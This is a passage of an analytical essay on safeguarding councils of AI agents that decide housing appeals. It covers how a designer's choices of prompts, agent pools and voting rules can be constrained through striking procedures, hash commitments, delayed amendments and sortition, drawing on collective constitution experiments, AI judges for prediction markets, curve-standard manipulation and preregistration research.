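The parties can divide the choices among themselves instead of sharing every one. One body might set the pool of agents, another the prompts and a third the voting rule. Suppose there are five acceptable pools, five prompts and four voting rules, which make 100 configurations, and each has an independent 10% chance of producing a refusal in a given appeal. A single designer who tries all 100 in secret is almost certain to find a refusal. The body that controls only the prompts can try five configurations, because the other bodies have fixed the rest, so its chance of finding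 one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

Collusion removes most of this protection. If the body that sets the pool works with the body that writes the prompts, they can try 25 combinations together, and their chance of getting the decision they want rises to 93%. All these chances are too high because real configurations resemble one another, but the larger ones should still be larger. The order in which the bodies act also matters. If the body that sets the voting rule can act after seeing the agents' rankings, it may not need an accomplice, since the five ballots in the earlier example could produce any of the three decisions, depending on the rule.

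Another method comes from labour disputes in the United States, where employers and unions often choose an arbitrator by taking turns striking names from a list until one remains. The head and the charity could do this with configurations that grant 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 of doubtful appeals. The head keeps striking the most lenient one left, the charity keeps striking the harshest, and 0.5 remains. When two parties want opposite things and the list has an odd number of entries, the middle entry always remains. This method can't end in deadlock, and it has no default outcome for either party to exploit.

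Striking gives power to whoever writes the list. If the head offers 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.9, the same procedure selects 0.2. Letting each side nominate three configurations and a neutral body add a seventh doesn't fully solve this. If the two sides nominate only extremes, each strikes the other's three, and the neutral body in effect chooses the configuration. Striking probably works best for choosing the models that fill the seats, because the parties can start from a public catalogue that none of them wrote.

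One party can also draft options while another chooses, but this constrains the drafter less than it does when two children share a cake. The child who cuts makes the pieces equal because the other child picks first. In a council, both parties get the same configuration, so the drafter has no such reason to offer fair options. A head who must offer the ombudsman two drafts can set a value at 0.1 in one and 0.12 in the other, so the choice hardly matters.

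The choice becomes valuable when a rival writes the second draft. If the head offers 0.2 and the charity offers 0.7, the ombudsman picks 0.7 because it is closer to 0.5. The head would do better with 0.35, but the charity can reply with 0.6, and so on until both offers are close to 0.5. Romer and Rosenthal contrast their setter with this kind of competition, in which the default should no longer affect the result. The competition requires a rival who has the skill to write and test a complete configuration and who hasn't made a private deal with the head.

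*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes something similar for AI companies, some of which train their models to follow a written set of principles they call a constitution. A hundred randomly chosen Americans would select three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to adopt one of the three.

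No single drafter would control the citizens' options. But the citizens would first spend three months learning about AI from materials that government and industry experts had compiled, so those experts would have some influence. Each company would also choose which of the three constitutions to follow, which would give it considerable power if the three differed much.

### Who turned the public's views into text

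Several AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave. These exercises concern training a single model, not configuring a council, but they show how much can happen between people's votes and the final wording.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. A sample of 1,002 American adults proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers used the voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups. They then scored each statement *s* by multiplying the estimated shares of the groups *g* that agreed with it:

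$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Multiplying the groups' agreement rates gives each group something close to a veto. If 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree with a statement, its score is only 0.38, even if the first group is twice as large and 77% of all participants therefore agree.

The researchers made the remaining choices themselves:

- They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because earlier pilots without this filter had produced poor data.
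- They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them based directly on Anthropic's existing constitution.
- They removed duplicates and statements they judged hateful, unclear or irrelevant, which left 275. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no means of reporting anything.
- They counted 95 ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the top-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas as well. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% agreement in both groups.
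- They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that".

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selecting, merging and rewording the statements introduced "researcher degrees of freedom". They had several people merge the statements independently, and they published the votes and code, so a critic can test a different cut-off. These steps make much of the researchers' discretion visible but do not remove it.

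The public affected the result. Only about half the concepts in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's, and the model trained on it showed less bias in all nine social categories the researchers tested. But the participants had no power to approve the final text, and Anthropic had no duty to use it.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) points out that the 79-page constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 doesn't mention the experiment. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* credits many people inside and outside the company, along with several Claude models, but *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that it doesn't specify who must approve changes. According to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, the company has also held discussions with scholars and clergy from more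 than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. These discussions may well improve the text, but they don't give the participants the power to approve or reject changes.

OpenAI gave its participants less influence over the wording. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports its survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible answers to between five and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, but didn't review the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. A language model then ranked the same answers based on the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time.

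Where they disagreed, a reasoning model or a researcher drafted amendments. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, and OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. In the setter model's terms, OpenAI chose the questions, wrote the drafts, controlled the default and had the only vote.

OpenAI's follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), made the step from opinions to text easier to inspect. It published some 15,000 criteria from the same survey for judging answers to 986 prompts. Participants wrote some of the criteria and rated others that the researchers supplied. Language models and human reviewers then reduced the criteria for each prompt from an average of 15 to at most four that were compatible and highly rated.

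One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list of criteria included one against unrequested moral or religious commentary and one for explaining the Islamic context. The short list has neither, but requires the answer to mention gender equality. A designer who turned public comments into a council's prompt would have to make similar cuts.

The full and short lists agreed about which of two answers was better roughly 90% of the time in the tests by Hitzig and colleagues. The cuts changed fairly little on average, but a designer with a stake in one case would look for the 10% of comparisons where the lists disagreed. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that the short list often reflects the dominant views among the participants. It favours criteria with high average ratings, and averaging protects a small group less than the multiplication that Huang and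 colleagues used. Because both lists are public, outsiders can at least see which criteria were cut.

Citizens' assemblies face the same difficulty. Their organisers often choose members by lot, and Baharav and Flanigan (2024) explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* that a transparent draw lets the public confirm that the organisers aren't stacking the panel. Even with a fair draw, the organisers can still shape what the panel does.

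France's Citizens' Convention for Climate brought together 150 people chosen by lot in 2019 and 2020. The government set their question, which was how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a spirit of social justice. The organisers divided the members into five groups by topic and arranged for experts to address them, and lawyers helped the members put their proposals into legal form. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three of the 149, and the government and parliament rewrote others. The members met again in 2021 and graded the government's response poorly, but they had no power to block it.

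## Fixing and publishing the rules before the case is known

If the head of appeals has a particular applicant's file while drafting the configuration, they can privately test drafts on it and choose a reasonable-looking one that leads to a refusal. An ombudsman and a charity could then sign that draft in good faith and still help the head refuse the applicant. The authority can remove this advantage by settling the whole configuration before the appeal exists and publishing either the text or a fingerprint of it, so that any later change can be detected.

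### Sealing a configuration

The procedure has five steps:

1. The head of appeals writes the full configuration into a single file.
2. A program joins a random number, called a salt, to the file and computes a hash of the two together.
3. The authority publishes the hash in a place that records the date.
4. The authority publishes the file and the salt, either at once or after the council has decided.
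5. The council runs from that file, and only on cases that arose after the recorded date.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If *m* is the configuration, *r* the salt and *H* the hash function, the published commitment is

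$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

where ‖ means that the program joins *r* and *m* end to end. Anyone who later receives *r* and *m* can compute the hash again and compare it with *c*. If the head has meanwhile changed "urgent need" to "exceptional need", the two won't match.

The salt matters when the file stays secret for a while. Nobody can reverse the hash, but an outsider can guess the file's contents and hash each guess. Suppose the authority is known to be choosing among 100 configurations that a working group discussed. Without a salt, an applicant's lawyer could hash all 100 on a laptop in a moment and see which one matches. With a salt of 256 random bits, the lawyer would have to try 2²⁵⁶ versions of each configuration, which is infeasible. If the authority publishes the file at once, it doesn't need a salt, but readers can still use the hash to check quickly that nobody has edited the online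 copy.

Publishing the configuration immediately lets people object to flaws in it before it is used in any decision. Sealing the file until the decision makes it harder for applicants to tailor their letters to the prompt, but objections then come too late for the first cases.

The date must come from outside the authority, such as from a newspaper, an official gazette or an independent timestamping service, because the authority could change a date on its own website. The authority must also keep to one commitment at a time. Otherwise the head could seal 20 different configurations, publish 20 hashes and, after reading an appeal, open only the one that leads to a refusal. A numbered public register, together with a rule for commitments that the authority can't or won't open, would prevent this. American courts may presume that electronic evidence was unfavourable to a party that deliberately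 let it disappear. A housing authority could similarly treat every refusal under an unopened commitment as void.

A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the recorded date. Proving that the council ran that file requires separate evidence, and no hash can show how many other files the head tried first.

### What the file has to settle

The designer can still decide anything the file leaves open, so the file's wording has to be precise. The third column below gives one possible answer for the housing council, but others would bind the head equally well.

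| Part of the configuration | Wording that leaves a choice | Wording that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Models | "A leading language model" | The company's dated version name for each seat |
| Prompts | "Agents assess urgent need" | The full text, and the program that fills in the placeholders |
| Sources | "The relevant papers" | Every document received by the closing date, in order of receipt |
| Temperature | Nothing | Zero for all five agents, plus every other sampling setting |
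| Number of runs | "Repeat if necessary" | The first complete run counts |
| Aggregation rule | "The majority decides" | The outcome with the most first-choice votes wins |
| Ties | "The chair resolves ties" | The tied outcome that is best for the applicant wins |
| An agent declines to answer | Nothing | The program asks once more, then records a vote to send the case back |
| Amendments | "Reviewed as needed" | On two fixed dates a year, for later applications only |
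| A model's retirement | "A suitable replacement" | A named successor, or human officers if that is gone too |

Companies often offer a label such as "latest" that points to the current version of a model. An authority that commits to the label lets the company change the council without notice. The rule on repeated runs needs particular care, because if the head may declare a run faulty after seeing its result, the head can keep rerunning the council until it refuses the appeal.

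### A judge written into the contract

On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay out if some event happens, and somebody has to rule on whether it did. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* (January 2026), Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, collected disputed rulings. One contract depended on an online map of territorial control in Ukraine, and somebody allegedly edited the map to change the result. Another market attracted more than $200 million in bets on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. The first ruling was yes, but holders of UMA, a digital token whose owners vote on disputes, overturned it. Hall objects that large holders can vote on contracts they have bet on.

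Hall proposes naming the judge in the contract itself. Whoever creates the contract specifies a dated model version, the exact prompt and the sources the model may consult, and records a commitment to them on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. Traders can inspect all this before they buy. When the contract is due to be settled, the specified model runs with that prompt, and its answer determines who gets paid.

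The proposal appeared on the website of a16z, a venture capital firm. Hall works with the firm's research lab and advises technology start-ups and blockchain projects, so the enthusiasm for blockchains is unsurprising. A housing authority could instead use a newspaper notice to show when it made its commitment.

Hall concedes that models make mistakes, that people could plant stories in the listed sources, and that a determined attacker might corrupt a model's training data. Hall answers the first problem by arguing that a model only has to be predictable, because traders who know its habits can allow for them in the price. Housing applicants can't refuse the contract or pay less for a bad judge, so advance notice helps them much less unless they can also challenge the configuration. Hall would also leave people to choose which models to trust and when to update them, which moves their discretion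 from individual rulings to the general rules.

Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* soon raised the further objection that the same model can answer the same prompt differently even with identical settings. The chips that run these models do thousands of calculations at once, and small differences in the order they finish can change the answer. A trader who lost could rerun the contract's judge, get the opposite ruling, and have no way to show which was the proper one. The EigenAI project reports that it got identical output in all 10,000 test runs by using one type of chip and rewriting the mathematical software.

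Exact reproducibility would help an auditor, but it would also let a designer who already has the case file learn exactly what the council will decide by running it once in private. Reproducibility is therefore safe only if the designer committed to the rules before the case was known.

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) measured how much answers vary in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* They took 259 disputed events from Polymarket, a prediction market that relies on UMA's voters, and asked five models with web search to settle each one three times. They counted each model's majority answer.

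| Model | Agreed with UMA's final ruling | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

DeepSeek agreed with UMA slightly more often than any other model, but it changed its answer on about one event in eight. Qwen did so on one in 26, which makes it the better choice if the concern is that someone might rerun the judge. The agreement rates aren't quite measures of accuracy, because some traders thought the UMA voters' rulings were wrong. The rates may also be too high, since the models may have used some later reports even though the prompt told them to use only information from before the vote.

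Committing to several runs makes the result steadier. If a single run refuses an appeal 10% of the time and the runs are independent, a majority of three runs refuses it 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Extra runs don't help when the council is evenly split on an appeal.

Combining different models improved accuracy only slightly in a test on 1,189 settled questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. When GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 answered separately and a program weighted their votes by confidence, they got 83.4% right, one percentage point more than the best of them alone. When they discussed the questions first, accuracy fell to about 76%, lower than any of the models alone, because confident wrong answers displaced correct ones. The models also tended to be wrong on the same questions, which limits how much voting can help. On the 47% of questions where all three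 agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time. A housing authority could commit to letting the council decide only the appeals on which its models agree in this way, and send the rest to human officers. Stronger models have come out since both tests, so the exact figures will be out of date.

### Why the author must not foresee the winner

Committing to a rule early works by keeping its author ignorant of whom it will favour, though this doesn't guarantee that the rule is fair. *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule, 2001) explains when this approach succeeds. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing who they would be in the resulting society. Real officials know who they are, so a constitution has to make them uncertain about which side a decision will favour. Vermeule describes four ways to do this: the rule can apply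 only to future events, cover people generally, last a long time, or take effect after a delay.

Vermeule compares three hypothetical laws that punish theft with death. The first applies to everybody who steals from now on. The second applies to everybody who has already stolen, so legislators need only check that they and their friends haven't. The third applies to anyone named Vermeule who steals from now on, and only one person has that name. Legislators therefore know exactly whom the third law threatens, even though it covers only future thefts.

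A council's prompt can resemble the third law even if it is worded generally and names no one. For example, it might tell the agents to give little weight to letters from private clinics when the head knows that only one likely applicant has such a letter.

The housing authority has a further problem. It already holds every file when an appeal arrives, because the applicant sent the documents with the original application. A configuration that the head seals the day before an appeal may come weeks too late, because the relevant date is the day the authority first learned the facts.

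Let *e* again be the share of acceptable configurations that refuse a certain appeal. Let *q* be the chance of a refusal when the head has picked the configuration by guessing what the file will contain. The guess gains the head

$$q - e$$

If the head knows nothing useful, *q* equals *e* and the gain is zero. The commitment achieves nothing, and *q* is 1, if the head has the actual file, the council's output is reproducible, and at least one acceptable configuration refuses. For a case in between, suppose that *e* is 10% and the head works from last year's application by the same family, which raises *q* to 60%. The head then gains 50 percentage points, even though the hash and date are genuine.

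A commitment is supposed to help secure what computer scientists and lawyers call procedural regularity, which means that everybody faces the same rule, the authority recorded it before knowing whom it would affect, others can reproduce the results, and no interested party controls any random choices. A corrupt tax office could publish the hash of its audit rule on time and still fail this standard if it had guessed what an enemy's tax return would contain and written the rule to match.

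A head who knows nothing about the individual cases can still target a category of people. For example, a head who wants fewer grants for people without a fixed address can write that into the prompt years ahead, although publishing the prompt can expose it.

### The elliptic curves

Cryptographers have already seen a careful public procedure leave its authors a great deal of hidden choice. In elliptic-curve cryptography, two people agree on a secret key by doing arithmetic with points on a curve

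$$y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$$

where all the numbers are remainders after division by a large prime. Most people use one of a few standard curves, so some organisation has to choose *a* and *b*. Public tests exclude curves with known weaknesses. But the organisation might secretly know of another weakness, one that affects a small fraction of the curves that pass, and pick one of those.

In *How to manipulate curve standards*, written as mock advice to a saboteur, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) calculated how easily it could do so. They had no secret weakness, so they substituted a harmless requirement that the characters BADA55 appear in one of the curve's coefficients.

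Several older standards computed a curve coefficient by hashing a published number, the seed, and called the result "verifiably random". The same researchers, writing as the BADA55 Research Team, explain that users could verify only the hash and had no evidence that the seed was random. A saboteur can try seeds in private until one gives a weak curve. Only about one coefficient in 4.3 billion begins with BADA55EC. With 41 graphics cards, the team needed less than seven hours to find a seed that produced such a coefficient for a 256-bit curve that passed the public tests.

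Brainpool, a German consortium, tried to do better in 2005. It took its seeds from the digits of the mathematical constant *e* (2.718…), which no saboteur could have invented, and then counted upwards until a curve passed the tests. But somebody still had to choose this "verifiably pseudorandom" procedure, and Bernstein and colleagues listed alternatives that would have looked just as natural.

| Choice | Options they used |
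|---|---|
| Constant, such as π, *e*, √2 or cos(1) | 17, or nearly 34 with reciprocals |
| Where to start in its digits, and whether to round | About 3 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of the counter | 9 |
| Length and byte order of the input | 12 |
| How to derive *a* and *b* from the seeds | 8 |

None of these numbers is large, but they multiply to nearly 900,000. The team identified millions of plausible procedures and tried about 2²⁰ (roughly a million) of them. BADA55 appears somewhere in *a* with a probability of about 1 in 2¹⁷, so they could expect around eight successes. They published one that starts from cos(1), with a respectable reason for every step. By the private-trial formula, they would also have had about a 63% chance of finding a curve with a real weakness that affected one curve in a million.

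Bernstein and colleagues report that people who see a single procedure find it very hard to imagine how many others were possible. Announcing the procedure early wouldn't have helped, because a saboteur already knows which weakness to look for.

The team also ran Brainpool's published procedure and found that it reproduced the published curve at only one of the seven sizes, 512 bits. When a candidate for *b* failed a simple test, the written procedure chose a new *a*, while the procedure that generated the published curves kept *a* and tried another *b*. The correct version appeared a few years later in a separate document, after a reader had asked for one. The BADA55 Research Team (2015) could find no correction to the original standard and concluded that apparently nobody had ever tried to verify the curves. The discrepancy looks like a mistake rather than sabotage, but it went unmentioned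 for ten years in a standard advertised as verifiable. Before the council opens, a housing authority should pay an outsider to rebuild a few test decisions from the committed file alone.

### Counting prompts

Choices in a council's configuration multiply in the same way. Suppose the head of appeals can choose between two ways of placing the burden of proof, six orders for listing the three outcomes, three definitions of urgent need, the full file or a summary, reasons before or after the vote, three temperatures and four voting rules. That makes 2 × 6 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 1,728 configurations. An applicant's lawyer who reads the chosen configuration may question the burden of proof, but probably won't ask why "refuse" comes first in the list of outcomes.

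Prompts differ from curves because similar prompts tend to give similar answers, whereas hashing scrambles its input so thoroughly that each new procedure is practically a fresh draw. In the labelling experiment by Baumann and colleagues, some 35 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about four independent tries. The head therefore can't count on finding a one-in-a-thousand result among 1,728 configurations, but seldom needs one so rare. If a tenth of the acceptable configurations lead to refusal of a doubtful appeal, the head will usually find a refusal with the equivalent of 20 independent tries.

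Using a fixed formula to pick the prompt, such as taking the first of five paraphrases in alphabetical order, still leaves the head discretion at an earlier step if the head writes the paraphrases or picks the formula. This approach uses the same idea as Brainpool and has the same flaw.

### How well scientists keep to their plans

Many scientists now commit to their methods in advance too, through preregistration. They deposit a dated plan in a public archive before they see their data, so that they can't quietly try one analysis after another until one produces a finding. Their record with preregistration suggests what a housing authority can expect from a published plan that people carry out by hand.

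In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined the 38 plans behind the first articles to earn a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science*. They had to exclude 11 plans, four because they couldn't tell which version was final and seven because basic details such as the statistical analysis were missing. Of the other 27 studies, two followed their plans and one disclosed every deviation. The remaining 24 had at least one deviation that the article didn't fully disclose.

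Many of these deviations were probably innocent, and some may have improved the research. But they were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and in the rules for excluding data (12 studies), where a small change can alter the finding. A council's rule for dropping unusable votes is also a rule for excluding data.

Later work found similar problems. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* covered 300 studies and found that plans often lacked detail and that researchers often deviated from them without disclosing it. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, only four of the papers assessed, or 28%, had kept to the plan or disclosed every change.

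The detail of the plan seems to matter more than registering it. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test results from economics experiments for *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* Registration alone made no meaningful difference to the signs of p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less of it. This doesn't prove that the plans were the cause, since careful researchers may be more likely to write complete ones. *Preregistration in practice* compared psychology studies with and without preregistration and found no robust evidence that it prevents p-hacking.

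Detailed forms help researchers write more restrictive plans. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* compared 53 structured plans, which followed detailed instructions and passed an independent check for completeness, with 53 that researchers had written more freely. A randomly chosen structured plan was more restrictive than a randomly chosen freer one about three times in four, but neither format removed all the researchers' freedom. An authority could use the table of ten parts above as such a form and have an outsider reject any file with a gap. The council's program can also read its settings directly from the committed file, so nobody has to remember or interpret the plan, as people in a psychology laboratory must.

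### Changing the rules later

A fixed rule can produce a silly result that nobody is allowed to prevent, even when everyone foresees it. Hall gives the example of a contract on when a US government shutdown would end, which relied on a federal agency's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the agency didn't update its site until the next day, so traders who had picked the right date lost.

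Better drafting won't prevent every such problem. Wen and colleagues also gave four models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket events, half of which had led to disputes, and asked them to identify the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the disputes seem to come from developments that the drafters couldn't have known about.

Vermeule recognises that officials who are kept ignorant decide with less information and may lose the energy to act when they have nothing to gain. A head of appeals who can't influence any current case might leave a mediocre prompt in place for years. The authority therefore needs a way to amend the configuration without reopening pending cases.

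Rules can also be written to take effect after a delay. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a change in the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next election to the House of Representatives. Vermeule argues that such delays can work better than making rules long-lasting, because officials who care mostly about the near future will ignore a long-lasting rule's distant effects, whereas a delayed rule has only distant effects for them to influence.

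For a council, the delay should run from the application, not the appeal. Suppose the authority takes six weeks to decide an application, and the applicant then has four weeks to appeal. An amendment that covers all appeals from next month onwards would govern people whose files the head can already read. If it covers only applications that arrive after it takes effect, the head has to write it before seeing the files it will govern. However, the old configuration must then stay in service alongside the new one for about ten more weeks. Fixed dates for amendments, perhaps two a year, also stop the head from timing a change to catch someone who is about to apply.

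If the old prompt wrongly refuses three appeals a week, thirty people will suffer over the ten weeks it takes to finish the old cases. But applying a correction to people already in the queue can harm others even if it harms none of those it covers, because places on a priority list are scarce and moving one applicant up moves another down. A head could also time a generous correction to suit a friend. These problems remain even if corrections follow a rule that may seem fair, like that of the US Constitution, which forbids retroactive punishments but usually allows retroactive benefits.

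It is safer to let the head suspend the council but not change it. During a suspension, human officers would decide the waiting appeals. They have discretion too, but applicants can at least find out who decided and ask for reasons. The suspension should cover every waiting appeal and last for a set period, say a month. Otherwise the head could suspend the council for an afternoon to take a single appeal away from it.

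## Deciding which agents can be drawn

A head of appeals who commits to five named agents years before an appeal arrives may still have picked them because they tend to refuse. The authority can take this choice away from the head through sortition, in which a lottery draws a panel of five agents from a pool for each appeal. Somebody still has to decide which agents go into the pool.

### How citizens' assemblies choose their members

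The most developed methods come from citizens' assemblies. Organisers write to thousands of randomly chosen residents, and those who volunteer form the pool. The organisers also set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. A program called a selection algorithm then draws a panel that meets the quotas.

The lottery is meant to stop organisers from picking people they like. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) recounts that an employee recruited seven members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly from personal contacts, which gave opponents reason to question the assembly's recommendations. Quotas are used because volunteers differ from the rest of the population. If 18% of residents but only 5% of volunteers are not very concerned about climate change, a plain lottery among the volunteers would give this group about five seats in 100.

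Quotas make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of selection. With *k* seats and *n* volunteers, the average chance is *k/n*, but members of scarce groups need a higher chance. Older algorithms filled the seats one at a time without accounting for the chances this produced. In one assembly with 110 seats and 1,727 volunteers, the average chance was 6.4%, but at least one volunteer had a chance of no more than 0.03%.

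Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, replaced this with the algorithm LEXIMIN. It raises the lowest chance of selection as far as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. There are too many possible panels to list, so the program starts with a few and finds the fairest lottery over them. It then adds the panel that would improve the lottery most, and repeats until no panel would improve it. In that assembly, the lowest chance rose to 2.6%. Across ten assemblies, it was between 26% and 65% of *k/n*.

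Raising the lowest chances of selection can push others very high, which rewards lying. Suppose, in an example adapted from Baharav and Flanigan, that 1,000 people volunteer for 20 seats, and the quotas require exactly ten people under 45 and exactly ten homeowners. The pool contains 250 young renters, 250 older owners, 499 young owners and one older renter. Any panel that meets these quotas must have as many young owners as older renters. Because there is only one older renter, the 499 young owners share at most one seat, and only when the older renter is also on the panel.

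| Algorithm | Chance for the older renter | Chance for each young owner |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax (keeps the highest chance as low as possible) | 4% | 0.008% |
| Goldilocks | 45% | 0.09% |
| Maximum entropy | 46% | 0.09% |
| LEXIMIN | 100% | 0.20% |

Under LEXIMIN, anyone who guesses that older renters will be scarce can claim to be one and be almost sure of a seat. Minimax removes that temptation but all but excludes the young owners. Baharav and Flanigan designed Goldilocks as a compromise. If π is the list of everybody's chances, Goldilocks minimises

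$$\frac{\max(\pi)}{k/n} + \frac{k/n}{\min(\pi)}$$

The first term grows when somebody's chance is far above the average, and the second when somebody's is far below it. If *c* volunteers lie, each can gain at most on the order of √*c*/*n*, provided every type of volunteer is common enough in the pool. Under LEXIMIN the gain can be on the order of *c*/*n*. On seven of nine real pools, the highest chance under Goldilocks was within 10% of the smallest possible, and the lowest chance was within 10% of the largest possible. The organisers can convert the Goldilocks lottery into a public list of equally likely panels while making these chances little or no worse. Volunteers can then check their own chances by counting the panels they are on.

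The third approach makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. It gives the same result as drawing *k* names from a hat and starting again until the quotas are met. Redrawing could take impractically long, so *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) presents a faster method based on counting the valid panels, which succeeded on 78 of 86 real pools. The approach doesn't guarantee any volunteer a reasonable chance of selection. It appeals to anyone trying to bind a designer because only one such lottery exists for a given pool and set of quotas. De Azevedo and Gölz write that their algorithm "leaves no room for discretion". Many different lotteries can give volunteers the same individual chances, so an algorithm based only on those chances leaves its programmer a further choice.

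That is true once the pool and the quotas are fixed. None of these algorithms limits who fixes them.

### A pool that somebody wrote

The organisers of a citizens' assembly can set slanted quotas, but they can't create the residents they draw from. American juries are also drawn from an existing population. According to *Adversarial Selection* (2026), a statute requires every federal district court to have a written plan for drawing jurors at random, and the process starts from a master list. Minorities are still underrepresented in jury pools, which researchers can show by comparing a pool with the people who live in the district.

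Agents have no such population. The head of appeals can copy an agent, reword its prompt or invent a new persona in minutes, and there is no census to determine how many budget officers there should be. Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* that a large enough panel drawn uniformly at random will probably resemble the population it came from, and that the size needed doesn't depend on how large the population is. The theorem also holds for agents, but it shows only that the panel will probably resemble the list of agents the head drew up.

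Suppose the pool has 20 agents, of which ten lean towards granting a doubtful appeal and ten towards refusing it. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each agent always vote as it leans. If *G* agents grant and *R* refuse, the chance that a panel of five has a granting majority is

$$P = \sum_{j=3}^{5} \frac{\binom{G}{j}\binom{R}{5-j}}{\binom{G+R}{5}}$$

The denominator counts all possible panels, and the numerator counts those with exactly *j* granting agents. With ten agents on each side, 7,752 of the 15,504 panels, or 50%, have a granting majority. Suppose somebody who favours applicants then adds near-copies of one granting agent, each with a slightly different prompt.

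| Pool | Granting | Refusing | Panels with a granting majority | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10 | 7,752 of 15,504 | 50% |
| Five near-copies added | 15 | 10 | 37,128 of 53,130 | 70% |
| Ten near-copies added | 20 | 10 | 115,254 of 142,506 | 81% |
| Five refusing agents removed instead | 10 | 5 | 2,502 of 3,003 | 83% |

The draw is fair in every row. Copying works because of that fairness, since each copy gets the same chance as an original. The last row shows that removing agents can be as effective as adding them. Removal may also be easier to defend, since the head can describe the five removed agents as outdated or unreliable.

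Quotas give the head another way to control the outcome. If the head reserves three of the five seats for agents "with experience of hardship cases", and all of those agents lean towards granting, every valid panel grants the appeal. The head also writes the labels that the quotas refer to, whereas volunteers report their own age and sex. The head could get LEXIMIN to seat a favourite agent every time by giving it a rare combination of labels, like the older renter's.

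The voting rule doesn't help either. Voting theory's independence of clones criterion, which *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) explains, applies only to copied candidates. A rule that meets it stops anyone from changing the result by splitting "refuse" into two similar options, but it still counts every copied voter in full.

### How many independent votes a panel has

Even if nobody selects the pool to favor an outcome, a lottery changes little when the agents in it make the same mistakes. The usual argument for a panel is Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) sets out. If every voter is right more than half the time and their judgments are statistically independent, a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added, approaching certainty. Five independent voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct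 majority 84% of the time.

Researchers measure how far models fall short of independence by recording which questions each gets wrong and calculating the average correlation ρ between these records. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail together. Correlation makes the average of *n* votes less steady, multiplying its variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. The panel is then only as informative as a smaller number of independent votes:

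$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

However many agents join, this number can't exceed 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured 21 judges that checked product data for online shops, some of which used the same model family with different prompts. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared frontier models (the strongest from the leading companies) with small open-weight models (which anyone can download) at picking the better of two answers.

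| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judges | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 |
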